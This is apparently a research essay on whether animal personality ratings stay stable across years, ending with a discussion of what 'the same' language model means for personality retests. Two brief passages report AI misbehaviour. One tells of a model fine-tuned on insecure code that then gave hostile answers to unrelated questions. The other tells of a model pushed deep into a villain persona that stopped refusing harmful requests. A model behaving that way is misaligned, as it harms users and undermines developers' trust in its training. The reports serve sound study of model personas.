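The fall in reactivity is the largest change in the study, and Rawlings and colleagues had not predicted it. They suggest that traits such as excitability and impulsiveness may change more than others as chimpanzees grow up. This is plausible, because 24 of the 50 chimpanzees were juveniles or adolescents in the first wave and all were adults by the second.

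But if growing up were the cause, the young animals should have changed more than those already adult. The researchers found no such difference on any trait, though they warn that the age groups were small. The fall was also about the same in males (0.53) and females (0.62). A new panel with different standards would produce a similar drop in every group.

The wording of the items supports the same conclusion. Fifteen of the sixteen reactivity items describe what most people would call a fault or a nuisance, such as "bullying", "deceptive", "stingy" and "socially inept". The other item, "calm", is scored in reverse. Five of the eight dominance items are also scored in reverse ("anxious", "cautious", "dependent", "fearful" and "timid"). Suppose the second panel was more reluctant to describe chimpanzees in these ways, and rated every animal 0.6 points lower on those five items and the fifteen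 negative reactivity items. Reactivity would then fall by 0.56 points and dominance would rise by 0.38, even if the animals had not changed. The observed changes were a fall of 0.57 and a rise of 0.45.

This explanation does not fit the change in extraversion. Two of that trait's six items, "depressed" and "solitary", are also unflattering and are scored in reverse, so kinder raters should have raised the extraversion score by about 0.2 points, but it fell by 0.08. Kinder rating also would not explain why agreeableness fell in males but did not change in females. A change of standards could account for the two biggest shifts in the study, but not for all of the results.

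The 58% figure does little to settle whether the chimpanzees changed or the new panel rated them lower. The second panel's averaged reliability for reactivity was .90, the highest of any trait, which lowers the threshold for counting a change as reliable. With the second wave's reliability and spread in the formula, an animal had to change by about 0.52 points to count on reactivity and by about 0.84 on dominance. The published percentages are close to what those thresholds would produce. The average fall in reactivity was just large enough for a typical animal to meet the threshold, while the average rise in dominance was only about half of what was needed. If the new panel had rated every animal 0.57 points lower without any change in the animals, more than half would still have shown a "reliable" decrease.

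A much better test would be whether the four returning raters recorded the same fall. Rawlings and colleagues do not report this comparison, and outsiders cannot make it from the published data file, which holds only one average per animal for each trait and wave. In the first wave, animals with high reactivity scores also showed more aggressive behaviour, such as displays. Counting that behaviour again ten years later would show whether it had become rarer, but the paper's behavioural checks all date from the first wave.

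The centre had also reorganised nine groups into six, many animals had moved to new enclosures, and by the second wave about half of a typical animal's companions were new. An animal may behave differently in different company, so a changed rating may be accurate. Rawlings and colleagues doubt that the moves had much effect on the second ratings, because there had been no major upheaval for several years and chimpanzee groups begin to settle down within a year.

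So the fall in reactivity remains unexplained. The rise in dominance has better support, because two earlier studies with different raters also found that males became more dominant.

### Two earlier studies

One of them is by King, Weiss and Sisco (2008), in *Aping humans*. They collected ratings of 202 chimpanzees on 43 adjectives, and 51 had a second set of ratings, on average 6.8 years apart. Rawlings and colleagues find the two studies' coefficients similar and take this as a sign that the results hold across questionnaires and populations. The last column shows their own figures converted to single ICCs.

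| Trait | King and colleagues, 6.8 years | Rawlings and colleagues, 10 years, as published | The same, single ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .74 | .85 | .75 |
| Extraversion | .48 | .71 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness, or low reactivity | .51 | .66 | .49 |
| Openness | .70 | .60 | .42 |
| Agreeableness | .39 | .54 | .37 |

As published, the longer study has the higher figure for four of the five traits, which would be strange because correlations normally weaken with time. If the earlier coefficients are also averaged ICCs, the published comparison stands. If they are ordinary correlations or single ICCs, the conversion resolves the discrepancy, and four of the five traits agree to within .07. Two colonies, rated by different people on different questionnaires, would then have produced nearly the same ranking of traits, with dominance at the top and agreeableness near the bottom. I think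 this is the best reason to believe that the low figure for agreeableness is more than an accident of one study.

Openness is the exception, possibly because the questionnaires define it differently. The Texas version includes "affectionate/friendly", as well as "intelligent" and "persistent", which King and colleagues counted under dominance.

Of the Texas traits, only dominance reaches the range of ten-year correlations quoted for people in the first section, .60 to .90. But people usually rate themselves, so the rater is the same in both waves, whereas most of the Texas raters changed between waves. A fairer benchmark would be people described by different acquaintances ten years apart.

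*Aping humans* also compared chimpanzees of different ages. Older animals had lower scores for extraversion and openness and higher scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness, much as older people do. The average amount of change was almost identical in the two species after adjusting for chimpanzees' faster development. The researchers concluded that personality matures similarly in both.

Comparing age groups is a weaker method than following individuals, because animals born in different decades may have grown up under different conditions, or the sociable ones may have died sooner. When King and colleagues followed the same animals over time, they found some evidence that conscientiousness fell, the opposite of the difference between their age groups. This also conflicts with the Texas result, since a less conscientious chimpanzee is roughly a more reactive one. The two longitudinal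 studies therefore gave similar results for which traits keep their rank order but conflicting results for the direction in which this trait changes. A change of raters could produce that combination.

Among the 202 chimpanzees, raters agreed with one another about equally well on young and old animals, and the items within each trait were equally consistent with one another. This suggests that the questionnaire works similarly at all ages, but it doesn't establish measurement invariance, because chimpanzees with the same level of a trait could still be rated differently on an item depending on their age.

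The other early study is Dutton's *Subjective assessment of chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) personality* (2008), which covered 23 chimpanzees over three years. According to Rawlings and colleagues, the correlations for single adjectives were mostly strong, but weaker for "persistent", "adaptable", "avoids aggression", "moody", "socially withdrawn" and "fearful". Several of these describe an inner state that raters have to guess at, and raters at Gombe agreed relatively poorly on items about emotional stability and vigilance. The weaker correlations may well reflect difficulty in judging these traits rather than changes in the chimpanzees. Single adjectives also contain more error than traits that combine several, so some weak correlations were likely anyway.

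### Gombe in 1973 and 2010

The longest gap between two sets of ratings comes from Gombe. In July and August 1973, seven researchers, including undergraduates and postdocs, rated 24 chimpanzees they had known for a few months to several years. Starting in October 2010, Tanzanian field assistants rated the same 24 animals as part of the larger project described in the first section. Weiss and colleagues compared the two sets of scores.

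The earlier researchers had used another questionnaire, the Emotions Profile Index. For each pair of emotions, the rater picks the one that suits the animal better, and the answers are used to score the animal on eight scales, such as aggressive, timid and trustful. Several of these scores correlated with the later ratings as expected. Animals rated as trustful in 1973 had higher agreeableness scores from the field assistants, gregarious ones had higher extraversion, and aggressive ones had higher neuroticism. Depressed animals scored lower on agreeableness and timid ones lower on openness. Unexpectedly, distrustful animals did not score low on agreeableness, and gregarious animals scored high on it.

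Eight old scales and six new traits give 48 correlations, so two or three should be statistically significant by chance. Weiss and colleagues highlighted correlations of at least .4, the average correlation over 40 years in a meta-analysis of human studies. With 24 animals, .4 is also almost exactly the threshold for significance. The correlations that fit the researchers' predictions are more convincing than the number of significant results alone, because the researchers used human studies to predict beforehand which scales should correlate.

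I don't think this shows that a chimpanzee's personality lasts for nearly forty years. The ratings were made almost four decades apart, but the behaviour they describe may be much closer together in time. Most chimpanzees at Gombe die before they are 40, and an animal that was 12 in 1973 would have been 49 in 2010, so the field assistants must have rated many of the 24 from memory, some of them long after the animal's death. Their ratings describe the years when they knew the animal, and the first assistants started work in 1969. The two sets of raters may therefore have been describing the same part of some animals' lives.

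Later ratings may also reflect an animal's reputation. One of the 24 chimpanzees was a female called Passion, whom the 1973 raters judged to be unusually aggressive, depressed and distrustful. From 1975 on, Passion and her daughter Pom killed and ate at least four infants of other females. This fits the early ratings, but the men who rated Passion decades later could hardly have forgotten the killings. In a sample of 24, one extreme animal can noticeably strengthen a correlation.

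The change of questionnaire adds another uncertainty, because the correlation depends both on how stable the animals were and on how closely the two questionnaires measure the same thing. If "gregarious" and "extraversion" would correlate at .60 when the same raters filled in both forms on the same day, and the animals' true stability were .70, the correlation across the decades would be about .42. Nobody has reported the same-day correlation for these animals, so their true stability cannot be calculated. A clear correlation across the decades is still evidence that something about the animals lasted, but the lack of one, as between distrust and agreeableness, could mean either that the animals changed or that the two scales measured different things.

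A field assistant at Gombe accidentally rated the same chimpanzee twice, three days apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at .66 across the 24 items. The chimpanzee can hardly have changed in three days, so even an experienced observer does not reproduce an earlier rating very exactly. This is only one case, but having every rater deliberately repeat a rating would take little effort and would provide the estimate of short-term measurement error that all these studies lack.

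In *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (2023), Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues compared the same 2010 ratings, for 34 male chimpanzees, with 37 years of records. Males rated higher in dominance and lower in conscientiousness held higher social rank and fathered more offspring, and these links were about equally strong at all ages. This would be expected if the ratings measure something that lasts through adult life. It cannot prove that they do, because each male has only one set of ratings and the raters already knew how most of the males had fared.

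### Behaviour over a quarter of a century

Researchers can avoid relying on raters' opinions by recording what the animals do. For *Long-term stability of chimpanzee personality*, Murray and Diaz (2025) returned to a group of zoo chimpanzees after 25 years. The first wave covered 59 animals and included both trait ratings and behaviour codings (systematic records of acts such as grooming, play and aggression). The second covered 19, and 11 chimpanzees were in both waves.

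The behaviour codings from the two waves correlated, most clearly for measures of sociability. This agrees with *Long-term repeatability in social behaviour suggests stable social phenotypes in wild chimpanzees* (Tkaczynski, Mielke and colleagues, 2020). The first-wave ratings mostly did not correlate with the later behaviour, as Murray and Diaz had expected. They argue that ratings and codings measure different things, since the ratings covered qualities such as intelligence, apprehension and gentleness that the codings did not capture.

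Murray and Diaz report trait ratings from the first wave only, so their study cannot show whether the ratings were stable. It tests whether old ratings predict later behaviour, which is a harder test than whether they predict later ratings. The prediction can fail because the animals changed, or because the ratings were never closely related to the coded behaviour. In Texas, though, the first-wave ratings did correlate with behaviour recorded independently at around that time.

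With 11 chimpanzees, a correlation has to reach about .60 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between an early rating and later behaviour were .50, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The 11 were also not a random sample of the original 59. Male chimpanzees with higher agreeableness scores tend to live longer, so the animals still available after 25 years may have been more alike in temperament than the original group, which would make any correlation harder to find.

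## Do other animals show the same pattern?

Monkeys' and dogs' rankings on a trait also tend to be partly stable over several years. As in chimpanzees, confidence and dominance seem more stable than most other traits. But the figures vary widely, and much of that variation comes from differences in the animals' age at the first measurement and in how researchers measured the traits.

### What the averages combine

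Freeman and Gosling (2010), in *Personality in nonhuman primates*, found a mean retest reliability of .58 across eight primate studies, for traits such as confidence and excitability. Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues (2013) found .43 across 31 studies of dogs, for traits such as activity, sociability, aggression and fearfulness. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, pooled 114 studies of many kinds of animal and found .37 for measured behaviour such as exploration, courtship and reactions to predators.

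The primate average of .58 probably describes short intervals, so it is not comparable with the ten-year figures for people and chimpanzees. *Personality Structure, Sex Differences, and Temporal Change and Stability* (Manson and Perry, 2013) reports that most studies of rank order in nonhuman primates had covered a year and a half or less. The dog average combines several kinds of coefficient and dogs of different ages. *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* (Riemer, Müller and colleagues, 2014) gives the mean as .30 for dogs under a year old and .51 for older ones.

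The gap between .58 for ratings and .37 for behaviour may reflect how each was measured rather than a difference in stability. A rating usually draws on months of acquaintance, while a behavioural test may last five minutes. Raters can also remember what they thought last time.

### Monkeys rated more than once

Three studies had people rate the same monkeys again after a year or more.

| Species | Animals compared | Interval | Raters | Rank-order stability |
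|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques, captive colony | All monkeys over a year old | One year at a time, over four years | Colony observers | Confidence stable at all ages, excitability and sociability only in adults |
| Barbary macaques, Gibraltar | 23 | About one year | The same two people | .70 to .88 |
| White-faced capuchins, Costa Rica | 21 | About four years | Different people at each age | .49 on average |

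Observers in the rhesus colony rated the monkeys every November, and the results appeared in 1980. "Stable" here means a statistically significant correlation from one year to the next, so a trait could have counted as unstable in young monkeys partly because there were few monkeys of that age. According to Manson and Perry, confidence was lower in late adolescence in both sexes, then stayed low in adult females but was higher in adult males. Although average confidence differed with age, the monkeys kept their standing relative to one another from year to year. Motherhood seems to have changed relative standing more, since females who had their first infant kept theirs on excitability but not on confidence or sociability.

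The highest retest correlations come from a study of Barbary macaques in Gibraltar, *Personality in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, by Konečná, Weiss and colleagues (2012). Two observers rated 17 females and six males on 51 items at the end of two successive mating seasons. The correlations were .88 for confidence, .86 for activity and excitability, .77 for friendliness and .70 for opportunism. The researchers standardised the scores and did not test whether the averages had changed.

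Some of that stability comes from the raters. The reliability of their averaged ratings of confidence was .76 in the first season and .83 in the second, so the usual correction for noise gives a true stability of 1.11. For friendliness it gives 1.08. Both values are impossible, because a correlation can't exceed 1. As with the returning raters in Texas, the likely reason is that each observer brought the same opinions of the monkeys to both seasons.

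Konečná and colleagues also examined whether their confidence ratings measured anything other than social rank. Between the seasons, some females moved by up to three places in the hierarchy and some males by up to five. In a statistical model of both seasons, confidence accounted for the stability of rank, but rank did not fully account for the stability of confidence. This is weak evidence about which causes which, because the model included only 23 animals and the two measures correlated at about .85. The two people who rated confidence also recorded which monkeys displaced which, so they knew each animal's rank when they rated it.

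The capuchin study avoids the problem of returning raters because each observer rated a given monkey only once, so its ratings at different ages came from different people. Between 2002 and 2011, 51 observers rated wild monkeys at Lomas Barbudal in Costa Rica on 26 items, and Manson and Perry analysed the 240 monkeys that had at least three raters. Of these, 21 had at least three raters at each of three ages (6 to 8, 8 to 10 and 10 to 12 years), which correspond to late adolescence and early adulthood. A monkey's reputation could still have passed from one group of field assistants to the next, although the researchers told them not to discuss their ratings.

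Scores on five traits at ages 6 to 8 had an average correlation of .49 with scores at ages 10 to 12. Manson and Perry consider this about the same as human stability between 18 and 30, the matching stage of life. All the traits except neuroticism were significantly stable. Correlations for single items ranged from .74 for "domineering" to −.30 for "reactive" (defined in the questionnaire as easily outraged or alarmed), with "tolerant" at −.04. With 21 animals, though, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .49 is about .07 to .76.

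With three waves of ratings, Heise's method can roughly estimate how much of the loss was noise. Averaged over the 24 items with adequate agreement between raters, the published correlations are .63 between the first two ages, .56 between the last two and .41 between the first and last. These imply a reliability of about .85 and a true stability of about .48 from the first age to the last, so most of the change in the monkeys' rankings would be real. The calculation probably exaggerates that change. Observers based their ratings on the previous 12 months, and the age periods adjoin, so some ratings from neighbouring periods described the same months of a monkey's life. This overlap would raise the correlations between neighbouring periods but not the one between the first and last ages.

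The rating method limits what the capuchin study can show in two ways. On nearly every item, observers had to give about 10% of monkeys a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. This kept the overall average close to 3, so the ratings could not reveal a change that affected the whole population. Raters also knew different sets of monkeys, so the same animal could seem aggressive compared with one set and ordinary compared with another. Manson and Perry think this may have made the items look less stable than they were.

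The evidence on average change in capuchins comes from comparing monkeys of different ages rather than following the same monkeys over time. Among those aged six and over, older monkeys were less open, less agreeable and more eccentric. Older chimpanzees and people tend to be more agreeable, so the human pattern of maturation does not hold for every primate, at least on this questionnaire.

### Measuring behaviour again

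If ratings reflect something lasting in the animal, they should predict what it does years later. *Personality Dimensions in Adult Male Rhesus Macaques* (Capitanio, 1999) found that ratings of males living in half-acre cages predicted their behaviour up to four and a half years later, including in situations unlike the original one. Males rated as more sociable had more friendly interactions, and those rated as more confident were more aggressive. This is a better result than the chimpanzee researchers got after 25 years, but the interval was much shorter and all the macaques were already adults.

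Other researchers test behaviour twice and don't use ratings. In *Temporal consistency and ecological validity of personality structure in common marmosets* (2021), Šlipogor, Massen and colleagues retested 13 captive marmosets in Vienna after four years. Each monkey entered a cage alone for five minutes at a time and encountered objects including a new toy, an unfamiliar fruit and a plastic snake hidden in leaves. In one test it had to collect mealworms near a lychee, which marmosets mob as if it were a predator, probably because its skin looks like a snake's.

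The researchers grouped the marmosets' behaviours into traits separately in 2012 and 2016, and the groupings differed somewhat. The trait they called exploration in 2016 consisted of much the same behaviours as boldness in foraging in 2012. Matching traits by content gave ICCs of .86 for this pair and .72 for boldness towards predators, while matching exploration in 2012 with exploration in 2016 gave an ICC of only .21. Comparing traits by name alone would therefore have suggested that exploratory marmosets do not stay exploratory. Using one scoring formula for both years would have avoided this problem.

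The published ICCs also need converting, because the paper describes them as ICCs for single scores but the F statistics show that they are for averaged scores. The single-score ICCs are about .75 and .57, with 95% ranges of .37 to .92 and .05 to .85. A third trait, stress and activity, matched in name and content, but its single-score ICC was about −.40. So two of the three traits showed the long-term consistency that Šlipogor and colleagues call remarkable.

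Marmosets whose breeding status had changed over the four years became bolder than those whose status had stayed the same. The effect was clearest in helpers that had become breeders. Like the first-time mothers in the rhesus colony, these animals had taken on a new social role. However, the order of the two changes is unknown, so a monkey may have become bolder before it became a breeder.

The dog study by Turcsán and colleagues is more informative about averages and individuals than about rank order. The 37 Border collies were between six months and seven years old at the first test and returned an average of 3.8 years later. Each test took about an hour and had 15 parts, from exploring a room to getting a sausage out of a bin. The researchers coded 70 behaviours from video and combined them into five traits.

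| Trait | Mean, first test | Mean, retest | Reliably up | Reliably down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity-independence | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Problem orientation | 0.01 | 0.52 | 5 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Novelty seeking | 0.04 | −0.18 | 1 of 37 | 3 of 37 |
| Sociability-obedience | −0.08 | −0.12 | 2 of 37 | 3 of 37 |
| Frustration tolerance | 0.00 | 0.17 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Activity-independence fell on average, and it fell reliably in 22% of the dogs. Chance alone would produce a reliable fall in about one dog. It is unclear whether the other 78% changed. Average problem orientation changed about twice as much, but fewer dogs changed reliably. Based on the published figures, this is probably because a dog had to change by roughly 1.1 to count as reliably changed on problem orientation, compared with roughly 0.55 on activity-independence.

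Having done the test before is unlikely to fully explain why the dogs were less active at the retest. Among 217 collies taking the test for the first time, older dogs were also less active, once the researchers excluded four old dogs with extreme scores. Familiarity is a bigger concern for novelty seeking. In the same comparison of first-time dogs, novelty seeking fell by about 1.7 standard deviations over a lifetime, but few of the retested dogs changed reliably, and one of them scored higher. Turcsán and colleagues suggest that keen dogs lost interest in objects they had seen before, while wary dogs grew more comfortable with them. If so, the retest did not measure quite the same trait, because the objects were no longer new.

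### Testing animals when they are very young

Breeders and trainers would like to know a puppy's adult personality before choosing a home or a job for it. Some test puppies within days of birth. Riemer and colleagues tested 99 Border collies aged 2 to 10 days. They put each puppy on a blanket marked with squares and recorded how much it moved and cried, then measured how hard it sucked on a finger. At 40 to 50 days they tested 134 puppies, including 93 of the original ones, on exploration, play, greeting a stranger, a moving toy and being held. They tested 50 of the dogs again at 18 months to two years.

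The newborn test did not predict behaviour at either later age once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the ten links they had predicted between the puppy test and the adult test, they found one: puppies that explored an unfamiliar room more actively also did so as adults. A study with about 45 dogs has only an even chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, so it could easily miss a few modest links. But if all ten links had been that strong, the researchers should have found about five.

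Larger studies of working dogs have had similar trouble. Riemer and colleagues cite one that followed 465 guide-dog puppies. Of the 450 that passed the puppy test, 66% eventually qualified, compared with 64% of all the puppies. Failing the test was more predictive, since 14 of the 15 puppies below the cut-off did not qualify.

There are at least two possible reasons for the poor prediction. The animals' rank order may change as they grow up, or the early tests may measure something other than the adult trait. Puppies and adults need different tests. Riemer and colleagues, for example, compared how seven-week-olds reacted to being turned on their backs with how adults reacted to a stranger approaching with a fixed stare, and these reactions may not reflect the same disposition. Puppies from the same litter also resembled one another on every trait at six to seven weeks, but the researchers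 found no clear litter effects in adulthood after correcting for multiple tests. The early test results may partly reflect conditions in a particular breeder's house.

Age also affects stability in primates, where the use of different tests at different ages is a less obvious explanation. In the rhesus colony, observers used the same adjectives at all ages, yet their ratings of excitability and sociability became stable only in adults. Riemer and colleagues also describe a study of pigtailed macaques that found large changes in behaviour between birth and ten months.

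### Interval, aggregation and trait

Correlations are generally lower over longer intervals. The clearest examples come from studies that measured the same animals at least three times. In infant macaques and baboons, several behaviours correlated between one 50-day period and the next, but Riemer and colleagues report that only 3 of 33 correlations between more distant periods were significant. Correlations for the capuchin items also decline, but more slowly. Comparing separate studies is much less informative. The Gibraltar coefficients are higher than the Costa Rican ones, but the Gibraltar study had a shorter interval, the same raters both times and mostly adult animals, and any of these could explain the difference.

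A year also covers more of an animal's life or development in some species than in others. The oldest marmoset in the Vienna colony was 14, so four years was a large part of a marmoset's life. The six weeks between the newborn test and the puppy test cover most of a puppy's early development.

Scores based on more observations are more repeatable. The capuchin ratings are an extreme case. On a typical item, one observer's rating had a reliability of .09, while the average over all the observers had a reliability of .81. If only one person had rated the capuchins, repeating the ratings a few years later would have suggested that they have hardly any lasting personality. The same applies to behaviour. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, argue that observed behaviour is highly stable if researchers combine enough observations. They assessed 20 apes, combining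 76 measures from 14 laboratory tests and two social situations into 19 traits. Their results support the argument about aggregation, but they repeated the assessment within 50 days, so it cannot show that the traits last for years.

Stability also varied by trait. Confidence had the highest coefficient in Gibraltar and was the only trait that was stable at all ages in the rhesus colony, and "domineering" was the most stable capuchin item over the whole period. Irritability and alarm were much less stable in the capuchins. Measurement error is part of the reason, since the averaged ratings had a reliability of .90 for "domineering" and .75 for "reactive", but correcting for it cannot make a correlation of −.30 positive. Manson and Perry suggest that neuroticism depends on passing social conditions. A male who joins a new group may become calmer if he reaches the top rank and more anxious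 if he does not, and a mother may be anxious while a strange male threatens her infant. Ratings of dominance may also be more stable because dominance is easy to see. If an animal keeps its rank, every new observer watches it win the same contests.

### Which animals are left to measure

Only 21 of the 240 capuchins had enough ratings at all three ages. Most males leave their birth group during adolescence or early adulthood, and any male that moved outside the study groups could not be among the 21. The collie researchers could retest only dogs that were still alive, had not taken similar tests in other studies and had owners willing to bring them back.

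Losing animals between ratings can bias estimates of stability in either direction. As in the 25-year chimpanzee study, the survivors may be more alike than the original group, which lowers correlations. But if illness changes an animal's behaviour before it dies, the animals that changed most are missing from the second round of ratings, and personality looks more stable than it was.

Leaving out the four old collies with extreme scores tripled the estimated lifetime fall in activity, from 0.33 to 0.98 standard deviations. These dogs were unusually active and poor at solving problems, which Turcsán and colleagues interpret as possible signs of age-related impairment. Three of the four were over 12 years old, while the oldest dog in the retested group was 11.

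## Who or what would have to stay the same in a language model?

When staff in Texas rated their chimpanzees again after ten years, it was clear that they were rating the same animals, because each chimpanzee had a single body and kept its memories as it aged. It is less clear what counts as the same language model. The file containing a released model's weights holds the same numbers years later. But thousands of computers can run copies of it at once, for different customers and under different instructions, and the company that sells the model can replace the file without changing the name. Before calling two scores a test and a retest, researchers have to decide whether they are testing the weights, a copy running under particular instructions, or whatever is sold under the name.

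### Five possible subjects

| Subject of the rating | What makes it the same subject | What stability would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every number in the file | The same set of contexts produces the same spread of answers |
| The deployed product | The name and the service | Users meet similar behaviour from one month to the next |
| The default persona | The character that appears when nobody asks for another | The same character returns in new conversations |
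| An assigned persona | The description in the prompt | The description produces the same character every time |
| A single conversation | The growing transcript | The character after 100 messages matches the one at the start |

A model with fixed weights is almost guaranteed to be stable over time, because it gives the same probabilities for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. It is uncertain whether its answers stay consistent when the context changes. A product built on the model can change even while the weights stay the same, because its owner can edit the system prompt or add a memory feature. The owner can also replace the weights, and users may notice little difference.

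Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which of these things, if any, has a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss a service that switches models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers counts one continuing entity in this case, but Beckmann and Butlin count two, because the new model receives only the text and has to build its own internal representation of it. For example, if the old model had already computed a rhyme for the end of a line, the new one may well produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin also dispute the view of Jonathan Birch, who thinks the links between one step of a conversation and the next are too weak for any lasting entity.

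Researchers can rate sociability without settling any of this. But they have to choose what counts as the subject, because two scores that are a retest of one subject under one definition can be a comparison of two subjects under another.

Asking a model what it is does not help much, because its answer can change with training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short statements about what "I" refers to. Before training, fewer than 1% of responses identified an exact copy as the model itself. After training, the figure was 70% in models trained to identify with their weights and 0% in those trained to identify with the running process. Hao and Ho add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their models' intended character leave the question open.

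### Cases where the subjects come apart

If a company changes its assistant's system prompt from "be warm" to "be brief" and the extraversion score falls by a point, the product has changed but the weights have not. It is less clear whether the default persona has changed, since a sociable person can also be quiet in a library. One test is to look at behaviour that the new prompt doesn't mention. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed much deeper into the character did not. They regard the first as a shallow role on top of the usual persona, and the second as a change of persona.

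A light fine-tune, meaning a little extra training, changes the weights slightly, and under the strictest definition Hao and Ho used, any change to the weights creates a different individual. That seems too strict for a personality rating, but the amount of training is not a reliable measure of how much a model's personality has changed either. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none.

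A company may also put new weights under an old name. Matching scores before and after the change are evidence that the product is stable, but not that any one model's personality lasted. Similarly, if a zoo replaced an ape with a similar one under the same name, matching ratings would show only that visitors could expect much the same ape.

In the opposite case, two different models are given the same persona, such as a gloomy poet. If the subject being rated is the poet, any difference between the two models' ratings is measurement error. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the choice of model for only 0.3%. When observers did the rating, the shares were 89.5% and 2.6%. These figures partly reflect the design, because personas chosen to contrast strongly will account for most of the variance.

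Beckmann and Butlin also imagine a user who grows attached to "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious. The user loses the account, then coaxes the same model into playing Aura again. The new Aura has the old one's temperament but none of its memories. When a persona shifts during a conversation, the temperament changes but the new character still has the whole transcript. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people regard him as the same man because he kept his body and his memories. Keepers can likewise always identify an ape by its body, so they know which animal to rate again even if its temperament has changed.

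### How far does the comparison with animals go?

Two runs of a language model with the same weights and context are independent draws from the same probabilities, whether they are a minute or a year apart. No passing mood can carry over between runs the way an ape's injuries and quarrels carry over to the next day, and correlations between runs cannot weaken with time as they do in capuchins and people. Two runs are more like the two ratings a Gombe assistant gave one chimpanzee within three days than like two days in an animal's life, because the difference between those ratings was also almost entirely noise.

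A long conversation is more like a day, because a quarrel at the start stays in the context and can affect everything that follows.

A system prompt can resemble a social role. Some rhesus females changed their standing on confidence after a first infant, and marmosets that became breeders grew bolder. Telling a model that it works in a pharmacy similarly sets a situation and leaves the character open. The comparison fails when the prompt names the trait. A macaque can't be told to be confident, but a model that scores high on extraversion after being told to be outgoing has mainly shown that it follows instructions. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt and the weights are then both the measuring instrument and the respondent. Researchers can also restore the earlier conditions exactly by deleting the system prompt, whereas they can't reverse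 a macaque's having had an infant.

Whether a new version of a model is like the same individual at a later age depends on how the developer made it. If the developer trained the old weights further, ageing is a reasonable comparison, except that the old version may still exist. Researchers can then give both versions the same questions at the same time, which is impossible with an ape and its younger self. Two versions that started from the same weights and then had different training are more like siblings. If the developer started from scratch, the new version is a successor, and any resemblance comes from similar training data and methods. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened.

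A match between versions may not show that a personality has persisted. Young puppies from the same litter resembled one another, so relatives can have similar scores even if no individual has kept its personality. Unrelated models are similar too. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism, so two versions may match only because most models do. A better test is whether versions from one family are more alike than models from different families.

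### Three views of what a score describes

In psychology, Whole Trait Theory treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour around a stable level. Harry and Feng (2026) use it in *Personas Are Not People* to criticise simulated people whose written profiles never change. Most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within each person rather than between people. Harry and Feng cite a study of Reddit users that put the within-person share at 72% to 74%, including measurement noise. Talkative people are often quiet, but their average talkativeness and how much they vary around it persist.

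If this view applies to models, a model can have a lasting trait even if its answers change with the prompt, as long as the same sample of situations gives the same average and spread when tested again. Choosing that sample is difficult. A person's situations come from their own life, while a model's come from whoever writes the prompts, so a researcher can raise or lower the average by choosing different ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* that models' traits are driven by the input and not fixed at all.

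Another view, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), compares a language model to an author or actor. The model learns to simulate many characters in early training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a trait such as agreeableness belongs to the Assistant rather than to the weights, just as a hero's traits belong to the hero rather than to the novelist. A study of stability should therefore measure whether the same Assistant keeps appearing.

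Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and it also needs a way to tell one character from another. Based on patterns in models' internal activity, Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a few personas occupy separate regions with natural boundaries, but this is still a hypothesis. Without such boundaries, a slow drift has no point at which one persona ends and another begins.

Zierahn and colleagues doubt that questionnaires written for people measure personality in models. *LLMs Aren't Human* lists six characteristics of a trait: it is internal, stable over time, consistent across situations and different between individuals, and it influences behaviour and usefully summarises it. The researchers conclude that models fully meet none of the six, although they call the evidence on stability over time insufficient and inconclusive.

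In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), the same group gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. The original human questions could not describe the models adequately until they were adapted. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92.

The merging is the more serious problem for studying stability. Rankings on those four traits would be almost identical, so if a ranking lasted, researchers could not tell which trait had lasted. The ranking might instead reflect a general tendency to give socially desirable answers. Comparisons of models before and after training to follow instructions suggested that this training pushes scores toward such answers.

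The 3% is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what makes up the other 97%. If the 97% were random error, averaging 100 scores per model would measure the differences between models with a reliability of .76. If it came from models reacting differently to particular questions, repeating the same questions would not average it out.

Animal research partly supports the sceptics, since researchers had to add dominance to the five human traits to describe chimpanzees. Zierahn and colleagues want traits suited to models, and suggest looking at how strictly a model follows instructions, how it writes and how readily it adapts. Lin also calls for concepts designed for models, because an answer to "I worry about the future" presupposes a persistent self and an experience of time, and nobody has shown that models have either.

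### Splitting up the variation

Scores from many models, tested in many ways, vary for several reasons. If researchers test every combination equally often, they can write the total variance as a sum:

total = model + version + context + wording + run + interactions

"Model" stands for average differences between model families, and "version" for differences between releases within a family. "Run" stands for the differences that remain when everything else is the same. An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of factors. Suppose one model scores 4 for extraversion in casual chat and 3 in customer service, while another scores 3 in casual chat and 4 in customer service. Both models and both contexts average 3.5, so all the variation comes from the interaction between model and context.

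Which terms count as noise depends on the view:

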